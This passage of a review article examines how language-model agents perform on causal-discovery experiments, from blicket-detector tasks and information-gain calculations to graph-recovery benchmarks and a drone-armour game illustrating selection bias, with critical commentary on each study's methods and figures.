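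Queries can help with both failures because a wrong rule soon leads to a wrong prediction. They helped less on more complex programs but more on equations with more goods. Queries also helped Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in nearly all tests. They did not help GPT-4o infer the winning condition of a board game, where each query required it to set up a position, choose a move and predict the result. Geng and colleagues suspect that such queries were too hard for the model to design well.

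### The object detector

The object-detector task is closer to a causal system than Geng and colleagues' hidden functions, which are not causal in any rich sense. Psychologists have used the task for decades to study how children learn about causes. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version. A machine lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it, and the learner has to find out which objects are blickets. One blicket is enough under a disjunctive or "any" rule, but under a conjunctive or "all" rule, all of them must be on the machine together.

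The answer is specific to one machine, so nobody can know it from reading, but a learner can know beforehand what kinds of rule to expect. Kosoy and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five explore a machine with three objects. Some had first seen two other machines, one for each rule, while others had seen demonstrations that left the rule unclear. The children who had seen both rules tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 for the others. Knowing the possible rules seems to have made them test more combinations.

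### How much a test can reveal

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used a version with four objects. There are 16 possible sets of causes, from none of the objects to all four, and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. Suppose that objects 1 and 2 are the causes, and that a machine with no causes never switches on under either rule. A natural way to start is to test each object alone:

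| Object tested alone | Result under the "any" rule | Hypotheses left | Result under the "all" rule | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 9 | off | 23 |
| 2 | on | 4 | off | 18 |
| 3 | off | 2 | off | 15 |
| 4 | off | 1 | off | 13 |

If the machine follows the "any" rule, four tests identify the correct hypothesis. They rule out every "all" hypothesis, because a machine that requires all its causes to be present cannot respond to object 1 alone and also to object 2 alone.

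Under the "all" rule, the machine stays off four times. This excludes every "any" hypothesis except the one with no causes, but only four "all" hypotheses, those with a single cause. Thirteen hypotheses remain: the six pairs, the four triples, the full set and the empty set under the "all" rule, and the empty set under the "any" rule.

Information gain measures this progress in bits, where each bit halves the number of hypotheses. If N hypotheses fit the evidence before a test and M fit it afterwards, the gain is log₂(N/M). The four tests yield log₂(32/1) = 5 bits under the "any" rule but only log₂(32/13) ≈ 1.3 bits under the "all" rule.

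Whether an "all" rule takes more evidence to establish than an "any" rule, as Samiei and colleagues say, depends on which tests the learner runs. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the causes, and the learner puts three of the four objects on the machine at a time, leaving out a different one each time. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays off when object 1 or object 2 is missing and comes on otherwise, so only the correct hypothesis fits the results. Under the "any" rule, it comes on every time, and 11 hypotheses remain. Testing each object alone and then leaving out each in turn takes eight tests, which are enough to identify the correct hypothesis whenever there are two causes.

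Information gain can also help in choosing a test before seeing its result. Of the 32 hypotheses, 9 predict that object 1 alone will switch on the machine, so if all 32 are equally likely, the expected gain from testing it is 0.86 bits. For objects 1 and 2 together, 15 predict "on" and 17 predict "off", so the expected gain is 0.997 bits. A test with two possible results cannot have an expected gain above 1 bit, so testing a pair is almost the best possible start.

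The measure shows only what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the results, so an agent can collect all 5 bits and still give the wrong answer.

### Adults and six models

Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults and called the causes "nexioms", so that familiarity with the many studies of blickets would be less help. One group of 102 explored freely, and half of them faced each rule. They decided when to stop, and then had to name the causes and choose between the two rules, which the researchers described only at that point. Six language models did the same task 24 times under each rule. A run counted as a success if both the objects and the rule were right:

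| Who explored | Successes, "any" rule | Successes, "all" rule | Average tests in successful "all" runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| deepseek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

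Every model did worse under the "all" rule, but the models differed widely. GPT-5 succeeded in 92% of its runs, while 67% of the adults succeeded. The 24 runs are weaker evidence than 24 independent runs would be, because they repeat six pairs of causes four times each, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

Stopping too soon may explain many of the human failures. Adults under the "all" rule ran 9.6 tests on average, and those who succeeded ran 11.2. This implies that those who failed averaged only about six.

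Samiei and colleagues also say that even strong models generally remained below the "top humans" under the "all" rule. No model could have beaten that group, because it is defined as the participants with perfect accuracy. The fair accuracy comparison is with all 51 adults, whom GPT-5 outperforms.

The yoked groups show that choosing helped people. Each of 102 passive observers watched the tests and results of one active participant. Another 102 people, the passive proposers, suggested tests of their own but saw the results of an active participant's tests. Under the "all" rule, the groups scored as follows:

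| Group | Named exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Passive observers | 45% | 69% |
| Passive proposers | 12% | 57% |

With 51 people in each group, the gap between explorers and observers in naming the objects is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap in choosing the rule could be. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the difference must come from how they used it. Perhaps an observer who wondered about object 3 had to watch someone else investigate object 1.

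Samiei and colleagues take the proposers' low scores as evidence that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. That is plausible, but a proposer who thought a result came from their own suggestion would have been misled. The low scores may therefore reflect misleading evidence as well as a lack of control.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". The study cannot show this, because it reports no condition in which a model only watched. A model that does badly when it explores might do even worse as an observer, or it might do better with tests chosen by GPT-5.

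### A bias towards "any" rules

In an earlier study, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explore the machine themselves, and also gave several models identical records of exploration to draw conclusions from. Models answered better when the records came from a program that chose tests for their information gain, so poor choice of tests was part of the problem. But they still did worse on "all" rules, so they also had trouble drawing the right conclusion from good evidence. CausaLab, the synthetic laboratory from the first section, can also supply an agent with ready-made intervention records.

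The bias towards "any" rules appeared across model families, model sizes and prompt styles, and performance fell as the number of objects grew. Adults have a similar bias, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked it up from human text. They repeated an experiment in which objects A and B each fail to switch on the machine alone, A and C together switch it on, and nobody tests C alone. C may be the only cause, or the machine may need both A and C. Both hypotheses predict the results equally well, so the results shouldn't change which one a learner favours. Whether the learner calls A a blicket therefore shows what it already believed about the rule. The models' answers resembled those of adults more than those of children, who are more willing to accept an "all" rule.

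Testing C alone would settle the question, but a learner who never considers the "all" rule has no reason to do it. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore had the model list many hypotheses before it began, discarded duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. The model then repeatedly chose an action to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible and updated the list after seeing the result. With eight objects there are 512 hypotheses. Once the initial list was long enough, the agents explored better and did as well on "all" rules as on "any" rules. The model's parameters did not change, so it could already state the right hypotheses but did not use them without the procedure.

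Models also tend to choose tests that agree with their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time, although the rule is just that the numbers increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the error. The models' version used a variety of rules and allowed 45 turns. GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of games and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. For every 100 tests that fitted its current guess, GPT-4o ran 25 that contradicted it, compared with 66 for Gemini.

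Tests that fit the guess can be useful, since they can expose a guess that is broader than the true rule. Factors other than this bias also matter. When three Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, they found more rules even though they ran a smaller proportion of contradicting tests.

Instructions developed for people raised average success from 42% to 56% across the six models that reasoned at length. One instruction was to build a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and another was to track two complementary rules. The instruction to track two rules lowered success for three of the other five models, perhaps because they couldn't handle the extra demands.

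### When the true rule is not among the hypotheses

GX-Chen and colleagues' procedure works only if the list contains the correct answer. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the company Amigo AI, studied a case where the list probably doesn't. They tested scaffolding, the prompts and code that guide what a model does.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, solved every problem in the ordinary task without scaffolding, under both the "any" and the "all" rule. Language models are therefore not inherently weak at "all" rules. It may have succeeded partly because the prompt named both rules in advance, whereas Samiei and colleagues' participants heard about them only after exploring.

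The harder version has five objects and a rule that changes without warning. At first the machine needs A and B together, and after a set number of activations it needs C, D and E instead. Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had no scaffolding. The second followed a four-phase plan to test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. The third had the same plan plus monitors, which used a smaller model to check for signs that the plan no longer fitted the evidence. If the monitor for rule changes found such signs, it added a phase to the plan and alerted the agent that the rule seemed to have changed.

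| Agent, 50 runs each | Correct overall | Answered before seeing any result under the new rule | Correct after seeing such a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffolding | 35 | 7 | 22 of 30 |
| Four-phase plan | 34 | 14 | 31 of 33 |
| Plan and monitors | 45 | 3 | 41 of 43 |

The remaining runs ended before the rule changed, and all of those answers were correct. The plan raised accuracy from 73.3% to 93.9% in runs where the agent had seen at least one result under the new rule. It did not raise the overall score, because the agent more often triggered the change and then answered immediately. The monitors largely prevented this but added little to accuracy once the agent had seen the new evidence.

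The 73.3% and 93.9% figures need some caution. Alderete and colleagues adopted this way of counting after earlier runs had shown agents answering too soon. It also compares different selections of runs, since each agent's behaviour determines which runs count. The overall rise from 34 to 45 correct answers does not have that weakness.

How much of the new hypothesis came from the agent is also debatable. The designers had written the monitor for rule changes in advance, so the agent with monitors did not have to think of a rule change on its own. The agent without scaffolding still found the new rule in 22 of 30 runs. In its eight failures it named all five objects as causes, which suggests that it noticed the change but did not run the tests needed to narrow them down.

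The scaffolding did not reliably help with two other surprises. When the order of placing the objects mattered, the agent with monitors succeeded in 30% of runs and the agent without scaffolding in 20%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the right objects switched on the machine only 70% of the time, all three agents scored between 73% and 77%. A monitor detected the randomness in 77% of those runs, but the phase it added gave the agent no structured way to combine results from repeated tests and distinguish a cause that sometimes fails from an object that does nothing.

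## Recovering a hidden causal graph with a limited number of interventions

The object-detector task has two possible rules and a few objects. Most systems allow many more causal structures, and each experiment takes time or money, so an agent has to find the causal graph in a limited number of experiments. Its performance is easier to judge if we know how few a perfect experimenter would need.

### The smallest number of experiments

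In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments are needed, in the worst case, to recover the causal graph of N variables. They assume that the graph has no loops, that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias, and that each experiment reveals every conditional independence without error. An experiment randomizes some of the variables, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and records all of them. Observing without randomizing anything also counts as an experiment.

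Suppose an experimenter randomizes A and leaves B alone. If B depends on A whichever other variables are held fixed, A is a direct cause of B. If it does not, either B causes A or the two have no direct link, because randomizing A removes any effect of B on A. An experiment that randomizes neither variable shows whether they are linked but may not show the direction, and one that randomizes both reveals nothing about the link. In the worst case, every pair therefore needs two tests. The first must randomize exactly one of the two variables, and the second must randomize either neither variable or only the one that the first left alone.

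If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to recover a causal graph of N variables, for any N above 2. In the worst case, every strategy needs that many, even one that picks each experiment after seeing the last result. The worst case occurs when every pair of variables is linked and the experimenter happens to start with the final effects, where randomizing reveals the least.

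If each experiment can randomize any number of variables, ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments are enough to recover the causal graph of N variables, where the brackets mean rounding down. Seven variables, for example, need only three experiments. Each variable gets a different three-digit binary label, excluding 111. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomizes exactly one of them. The label 111 is excluded because a variable with that label would be randomized every time, and no experiment could detect another variable's effect on it. That leaves seven labels, so an eighth variable requires a fourth experiment.

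| Variables | Experiments needed in the worst case, one variable at a time | Experiments needed in the worst case, any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 |

Many systems let an experiment randomize several variables at once, but only up to a limit. For N variables and a limit of k per experiment, with k below N/2, the bound on the number of experiments is (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k. With 16 variables and a limit of four, the bound is seven experiments, compared with 15 when only one variable can be randomized at a time and five when there is no limit.

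These bounds count experiments but not the readings each one takes, and noisy systems may need many readings. Prior knowledge that rules out some graphs can reduce the number of experiments needed, while hidden common causes can increase it. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that N experiments on single variables are always enough when there are hidden common causes.

### Predicting a crystal's frequency and recovering its graph

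*Auto-Bench* (2025) was an early test of language models on this problem. Models chose interventions in simulated chemical and social systems and learned the results from an oracle, a program with access to the hidden graph. The models of the time, including GPT-4, did much worse as the problems became more complex. The benchmark's developers retitled it in 2026 as a test of "structured state tracking" instead of scientific discovery.

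CausaLab, the synthetic laboratory of Yang and colleagues, also tests whether an agent can use what it has found. Each episode has a new causal model with three to seven variables, one of which is the resonance frequency of a crystal. The agent reads a few records of earlier crystals, experiments on one crystal, and then has to predict another crystal's frequency from that crystal's other properties. It also writes down its current graph and its equation for the frequency, and a program compares these with the true ones.

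An intervention in CausaLab shifts a property without fixing its value. Suppose temperature = 20 + 0.5 × pressure, and the pressure is 40. If the agent enters 50 for the temperature, the 20 in the equation becomes 50 and the temperature rises from 40 to 70. Eberhardt and colleagues assume a different kind of intervention, which would break the temperature's link with pressure. Both kinds show what temperature affects, but an agent that confuses them will get its equations wrong.

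For k variables, the agent may make 4(k − 1) interventions. This is generous, because the standard equations are linear and noise-free, so one measurement is enough to find the exact effect of a shift. In the chain from the website example, with the noise removed, shifting A by 10 raises B by 8 and C by 4, while shifting B by 10 raises C by 5 and leaves A unchanged. The rise of 4 in C equals the effect through B (8 × 0.5), so A has no direct effect on C. By the same arithmetic, an agent that can shift every property except the frequency could recover the whole graph from a starting measurement and k − 1 shifts. With six variables, that is five of the 20 interventions allowed.

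Yang and colleagues score a graph by its F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of the true arrows that it names. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length ("GPT-5.2-high"), had these results with six variables:

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Precision, all arrows | Recall, all arrows | F1, all arrows | F1, arrows into frequency |
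|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 5 records and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Yang and colleagues take the contrast between 92% and 0.47 as evidence that an agent can predict correctly without recovering the mechanism. The other columns suggest a milder reading, that the agent recovered the part of the mechanism it needed for the task. With records alone, it found every arrow into the frequency and made no false claims, but it left out most of the arrows between the other properties. The prediction depends only on the equation for the frequency, which is the same for every crystal, so the agent could work out that equation from records. The base values of the other properties vary between crystals, which makes their links harder to find without intervening.

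With five records, the graph score rose from 0.47 with no interventions to 0.79 with five. Another 15 interventions made almost no difference. Accuracy did not improve and may have fallen, though with at most 50 graphs per setting, the gap between 92% and 80% could be due to chance.

The low graph scores for interventions alone are doubtful, because the agent had probably worked out more than it wrote down. With four variables, no records and three interventions, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly every time but scored only 0.32 on the arrows into it. It could hardly have made those predictions with the wrong equation.

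The smaller GPT-5-mini predicted only 48% of frequencies correctly when it chose its own interventions, with four variables, two records and 12 interventions. When Yang and colleagues gave it a series of informative interventions, its accuracy rose to 90%, but its graph score fell from 0.79 to 0.73. With six variables, accuracy rose from 24% to 44% and the graph score fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Yang and colleagues conclude that supplied records cannot replace the agent's own choice of experiments. However, the supplied interventions differed from the ones the agent would have chosen, so this was not a yoked control. The large gain in accuracy suggests that GPT-5-mini chose its interventions poorly, and the small drop in graph score is weak evidence that choosing them helps.

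The agents described in the first section left about half of their interventions unused, and in failed runs their final hypotheses contradicted their own data. The half they used was still twice what the calculation above requires, so they may have needed to check their hypotheses more than they needed extra data. When GPT-5-mini had to compare its hypothesis with all its measurements before answering, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 60%. If each figure comes from 50 runs, the gain is only six correct answers and could be due to chance, but the check takes little extra work.

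As the graphs grew from three variables to seven, accuracy fell from 100% to 64% for GPT-5.2-high and from 90% to 16% for GPT-5-mini. When Yang and colleagues kept the four-variable graphs but made the equations quadratic, GPT-5-mini's accuracy halved to 24%. Its graph score fell only from 0.79 to 0.74, so it still found most of the arrows but often got the numbers wrong.

### A classical algorithm as the opponent

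CausaLab's standard equations have no noise, but most real measurements do. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) used noisy linear systems of four to seven variables and gave the agent only 15 to 50 records. Each intervention fixed one variable and returned 10 to 25 readings. The budget was the minimum number of interventions needed to determine the causal directions that observation left open, plus at most two.

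Deb and colleagues compared language models with PC, a standard algorithm for causal discovery. PC starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables are independent once some set of others is held fixed, then uses colliders to find the direction of some of the remaining links. They added a simple "greedy" rule for intervening. The program picks the variable with the most undirected links and sets it 3 units above its average. If a neighbour's average then moves by more than 0.5, the program draws an arrow from the variable to that neighbour. Otherwise, it draws the arrow from the neighbour to the variable.

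The scores below count an arrow as correct only if its direction is right. The language models read the raw numbers without statistical tools.

| Method | F1, records only | F1, with interventions | Precision, with interventions | Recall, with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, plus the greedy rule when intervening | 13.6% | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
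| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% |

A program that ignored the data and drew random graphs scored 23.6%, slightly more than GPT-5.4.

Deb and colleagues attribute the difference to PC inferring few arrows and language models inferring too many. That cannot be the whole explanation, because guessing too freely would by itself raise recall while lowering precision, and both models had lower recall than PC as well.

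PC's score roughly tripled when it could intervene, although it had started low because PC leaves a link undirected when the records do not settle its direction. Interventions made no difference to GPT-5.4's score and may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Both models received informative results but did not turn them into better graphs. Sonnet did beat PC at the two levels with the fewest records, by 36.9% to 30.7% and by 31.9% to 15.2%, where there is too little data for PC's independence tests to be reliable.

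Deb and colleagues warn that the benchmark still needs calibration, mainly because its graphs are dense. The four-variable graphs, for instance, have five of the six possible links. On average, a random graph includes half of all possible links and gives half of those the right direction, so it recovers 25% of the true arrows without any data. When most links exist, few of its guesses link unconnected variables, which raises its precision. On a sparser set of graphs, the random score fell to 16.9%. The study used only eight graphs at each of six levels, two language models and one prompt design for each setting, so they present the results as an audit of the benchmark, not as a settled measure of what language models can do.

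### Newer models and the controlled comparison

Later in 2026, two studies tested stronger models. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The agent has to identify the direct causes of one outcome and estimate their effects. It pays for each case it observes and more for each case it experiments on. The variables have random names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

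Finding direct causes requires a controlled experiment, which changes one variable while holding the others fixed. In the website's chain, changing the number of workers changes the response time, but only through the load. An engineer who lets the load vary will wrongly list the workers as a direct cause. With the standard budget, a fixed statistical procedure that runs one controlled experiment per candidate cause named exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials.

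Of six models tested on the same 15 systems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per system and the other four ran at most one. One of the weakest models identified all the direct causes in 33% of its systems, although it had properly settled only 2% or 5% of the candidate variables. It must therefore sometimes have been right without the evidence.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to collecting evidence and the rest to interpreting it. The figure probably overstates the share due to collection, because they attribute each error to the first step that went wrong, and an agent that never tests a variable has no result to misread. A more direct test supports their conclusion. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received results from controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. It succeeded in nine when the results came from uncontrolled experiments, although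 it could have run better ones itself. The model could interpret good evidence correctly but often failed to notice when the evidence was unsuitable.

Liu and colleagues then tried several remedies that left the model unchanged:

- A budget 125 times as large raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%. The agent tested more variables but still almost never held the others fixed.
- Basic statistical tools did even better with the ordinary budget, because the agent could learn more from cheap records.
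- A limit on how many cases it could buy at once raised the share from 21% to 64%. The share of runs with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%.
- A written five-step procedure led three models that had never run controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per system.

The three models given the written procedure, a few lines in the prompt, reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments unprompted, reached 100%. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can supply the behaviour but not the capability. Their results support a more favourable view of instructions, because two of the three instructed models outscored the other two models that ran controlled experiments unprompted, which reached only 60% and 53%.

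The other study, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on repairing a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The agent can run 15 experiments, and in each it can set about 25 controls in any combination. The names are realistic, but the designers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide. A repair succeeds if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair.

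GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of the systems, averaged over three runs. A short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired 51%. The program had some advantages because it could request controls by identifier and kept all its data. The agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, though it could also run code on the stored data. When the agent could see its full history, the share of systems it both repaired and explained correctly rose from 41% to 56%, so poor notes can make an agent lose results it has already obtained.

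Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation stopped. The two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control on its own in more than 90% of systems but tried a working repair in only about half, usually because they lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control on its own in 59%. Across all 12 models, agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so finding a repair was harder for them than acting on it.

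No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the problem. Fixing one cause in such a system brings only a partial improvement, so the agent has to recognize that something else is still wrong. The short program did not solve these cases either.

### Questions put to the model instead of the world

In all these tests, the results came from a system outside the model, even if that system was simulated. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), an "intervention" is instead a question put to the language model itself. A model with fixed weights proposes several causal graphs from a text that lists which variables are correlated and which are independent. A program then finds a pair of variables on which the graphs disagree, and asks the same model whether one would change if somebody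 set the other. The program treats the majority of three answers as a 90% reliable result, updates the probability of each graph, and repeats.

Nobody ever sets a variable. Suppose the text describes the website's logs, which fit both the chain and the fork, and the program queries the model on whether setting A would change C. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes". The model receives the same text whichever graph is true, so p is the same in both cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of chain against fork by P(yes | chain) / P(yes | fork) = p / p = 1, so the answer should leave the odds unchanged. The program multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 instead. Three answers in favour of the chain would turn even odds into 729 to 1.

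Roy and Parbhoo argue that the model's answers are as good as a physical experiment if the model is right more than half the time. But a model that is right with probability p when the chain is true is right with probability 1 − p when the fork is true. These probabilities cannot both exceed one half, so nobody can tell whether the model is reliable without already knowing which graph is true.

Such answers can be informative when the variables have meaningful names, because a model's training text describes servers and their loads. But this general causal knowledge is not evidence about the particular website.

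A chain and a fork are Markov equivalent, as the first section showed, but the paper also states that they are not. Roy and Parbhoo themselves note that the two graphs imply the same independence, and elsewhere in the paper they call such a pair observationally equivalent. The text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two graphs apart, but the error leads them to claim that it does and that a language model merely has trouble picking it out.

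Roy and Parbhoo's main theorem concerns information that is present but hard to use. Under the theorem, a certain type of predictor can separate the scores of two candidate answers by at most Bκ√(2δ), where B limits the size of the predictor's weights, κ limits the size of the features it computes, and δ measures how much those features differ between the two answers. The smaller δ is, the closer the two scores must be. The theorem covers models whose training barely changes their internal features, and Roy and Parbhoo assume that this describes fine-tuning and in-context learning. Even if it does, Markov equivalent graphs pose a different problem, because the independences hold no information about which graph is true, and an outside program that updates probabilities cannot create any.

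The method did improve scores on Corr2Cause, an existing benchmark. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, went from an F1 of 34.2% when asked directly to 93.2% with the question loop. This is compatible with the argument above, because Corr2Cause asks whether a statement holds in every graph that fits the text, which can be worked out from the text without any intervention. Breaking the problem into small questions may simply have helped the model reason. Results on the larger benchmark are harder to interpret, because Roy and Parbhoo, who built it, describe its test labels as all negative. A program that always answered "no" would therefore be 100% accurate, compared with about 83% for their best agent.

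### Agents that operate formal algorithms

Roy and Parbhoo use a program to choose the graph, but their evidence comes from the language model. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should supply neither the graph nor the evidence. They propose that it may inspect the data, explain what each method assumes, run the chosen algorithm and help interpret the output. It may not add or orient an arrow, impose a constraint on the graph or state a causal conclusion of its own.

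Zheng and colleagues argue that readers need to know where each arrow in the graph came from. If an agent orients an ambiguous link, the arrow may reflect the data, something the model once read, the wording of the prompt or an invention, and nobody can tell which afterwards. If the agent drops a variable without reporting it, or lowers a threshold until an expected pattern appears, the result changes and the graph won't show it. Zheng and colleagues therefore allow background knowledge only as an explicit assumption that a user or an expert in the field has approved.

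The online platform causal-learn+ implements this division of labour. The paper illustrates it with a personality questionnaire of 50 questions and nearly 20,000 complete responses. The algorithm finds groups of answers that seem to share a hidden cause. The agent may point out that one group resembles conscientiousness, but it should present this as a hypothesis, not as a confirmed trait. The paper does not measure how this approach compares with agents that draw their own conclusions.

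The benchmarks provide some of that missing comparison. PC with a greedy rule beat both language models in Deb and colleagues' test, and a fixed statistical procedure almost never failed in Liu and colleagues' test. An agent that can run such procedures does not need to do the inference itself, so it needs less from training. It still has to recognize which procedure suits the system, and these procedures did well partly because the designers had built systems that met the procedures' assumptions. The short program in ACED was also poor at stating the mechanism, even when its repair worked.

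Agents with access to tools do not always use them well. When Deb and colleagues gave models tests of correlation and independence, the models ran more tests, intervened less and scored no better. In the study by Liu and colleagues, basic statistical tools helped greatly, but a second set, for checking causal structure, made no difference. The agent had never run the controlled experiments that would have supported a conclusion, so it had none for those tools to check.

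## Games and simulated physics where the evidence misleads or prior knowledge falls short

In the graph-recovery tests, the agent saw the result of every intervention it made. Many real experiments return only some of their results, and an agent that reads those correctly can still reach the wrong answer if the missing results differ from the ones it sees. In other cases no results are missing and the agent knows the relevant science, but it cannot predict from that science what will happen in a particular scene.

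### Drones with broken antennas

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 14 games in which an agent designs a drone by choosing how much armour, from 0 to 50, to give each part, such as the engine, wings and antenna. The agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches. It learns how many survive but sees damage only on the survivors. It then submits one design, which the game tests on 1,000 new drones. In 13 of the games, the agent wins if at least 75% of these survive.

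In six games, enemies find drones by the radio signals from their antennas. Storms break many antennas, and drones with broken antennas are more likely to return. An agent that sees mostly broken antennas on the surviving drones may decide to armour the antennas, which keeps them transmitting and gets more drones shot down. The best design leaves the antenna unarmoured, and about 82% of drones with that design survive.

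The agent's data suffer from selection bias, which arises when the process that decides which cases enter the data depends on the things under study. Suppose an agent sends out 1,000 drones and 600 return, 450 with broken antennas and 150 with intact ones. Suppose also that survival depends only on the state of the antenna. Two opposite explanations fit these records:

| Explanation | Lost with broken antennas | Lost with intact antennas | Survival if every antenna breaks | Survival if none breaks |
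|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working antennas attract enemies | 50 | 350 | 90% | 30% |
| Antenna damage brings drones down | 400 | 0 | 53% | 100% |

If the agent sent out 10,000 drones of the same design, about 4,500 would return with broken antennas and 1,500 with intact ones under either explanation. The agent could estimate these proportions more precisely from the extra data, but it would still learn nothing about the antennas of the lost drones.

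The agent can avoid this problem by controlling the antennas itself. It could send 20 drones whose antennas always break and 20 whose antennas never do, then count how many of each return. If working antennas attract enemies, about 18 of the first group and 6 of the second should return. If antenna damage brings drones down, about 11 of the first group and 20 of the second should return. The agent does not need to inspect the lost drones, because it already knows how many of each kind it sent.

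This works in the game only if the armour is low enough. A storm that does d points of damage leaves the antenna with strength HP = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d)), where x is the antenna's armour. While the antenna transmits, the probability of detection is p + 0.75 × HP/50, where p is a base rate. Once the antenna breaks, the probability falls to 0.3p.

If d is 50, the default armour of 10 leaves a strength of 35, which adds 0.525 to the probability of detection. Armour of 50 adds only slightly more, 0.60. An agent that tries only values above the default therefore sees little change and misses the large improvement at 0.

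Two of the runs that Chen and colleagues describe differ mainly in whether the agent tried setting the drones' antenna to 0. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b first guessed that more armour would help, set the antenna to 20 and got 6 of 10 drones back. It then suspected the antenna was the problem, set it to 0 and got 17 of 20 back. Batches this small could differ that much by chance, but the final design kept the antenna at 0 and 82.5% of the drones survived.

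MiMo-V2-Flash made the same first guess in a variant of the game. With the antenna at 15, it got 9 of 20 drones back and responded by adding armour to other parts. It never tried the antenna at 0, and only 53.2% of its final drones survived.

The successful run was not typical even of gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 65.2% over three attempts at that game. Some agents also abandoned good designs. In 9.7% of the antenna runs, the agent tried antenna armour of 5 or less but submitted a design with 10 or more.

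Chen and colleagues also count it as a failure that, in 74.4% of these runs, at least one part took no more than two different values. That is weaker evidence, because a controlled experiment deliberately keeps other parts fixed.

### Survival and understanding

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, with three attempts at each game. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival, 68.0%, while random designs averaged 52%. They put the best possible results at 78–85%. These figures cannot be a strict ceiling, because Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% in one of the antenna games.

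Two games in which conditions change before the final evaluation account for much of the shortfall. In one, antenna armour helps a drone in storms but harms it in clear weather. Storms affect 70% of flights during exploration and 30% in the final evaluation. By the game's equations, ignoring a bonus for engine armour, a drone with antenna armour of 30 survives 98% of storms and 2% of clear flights, so its overall survival rate falls from 69% during exploration to 31% in the final evaluation.

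The models averaged 25% in this game, so many of them may have chosen well for the weather they had seen. An agent can learn both effects of the armour by experiment, but not how often storms will come later. Without these two games, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 74.4%, just below the usual winning threshold.

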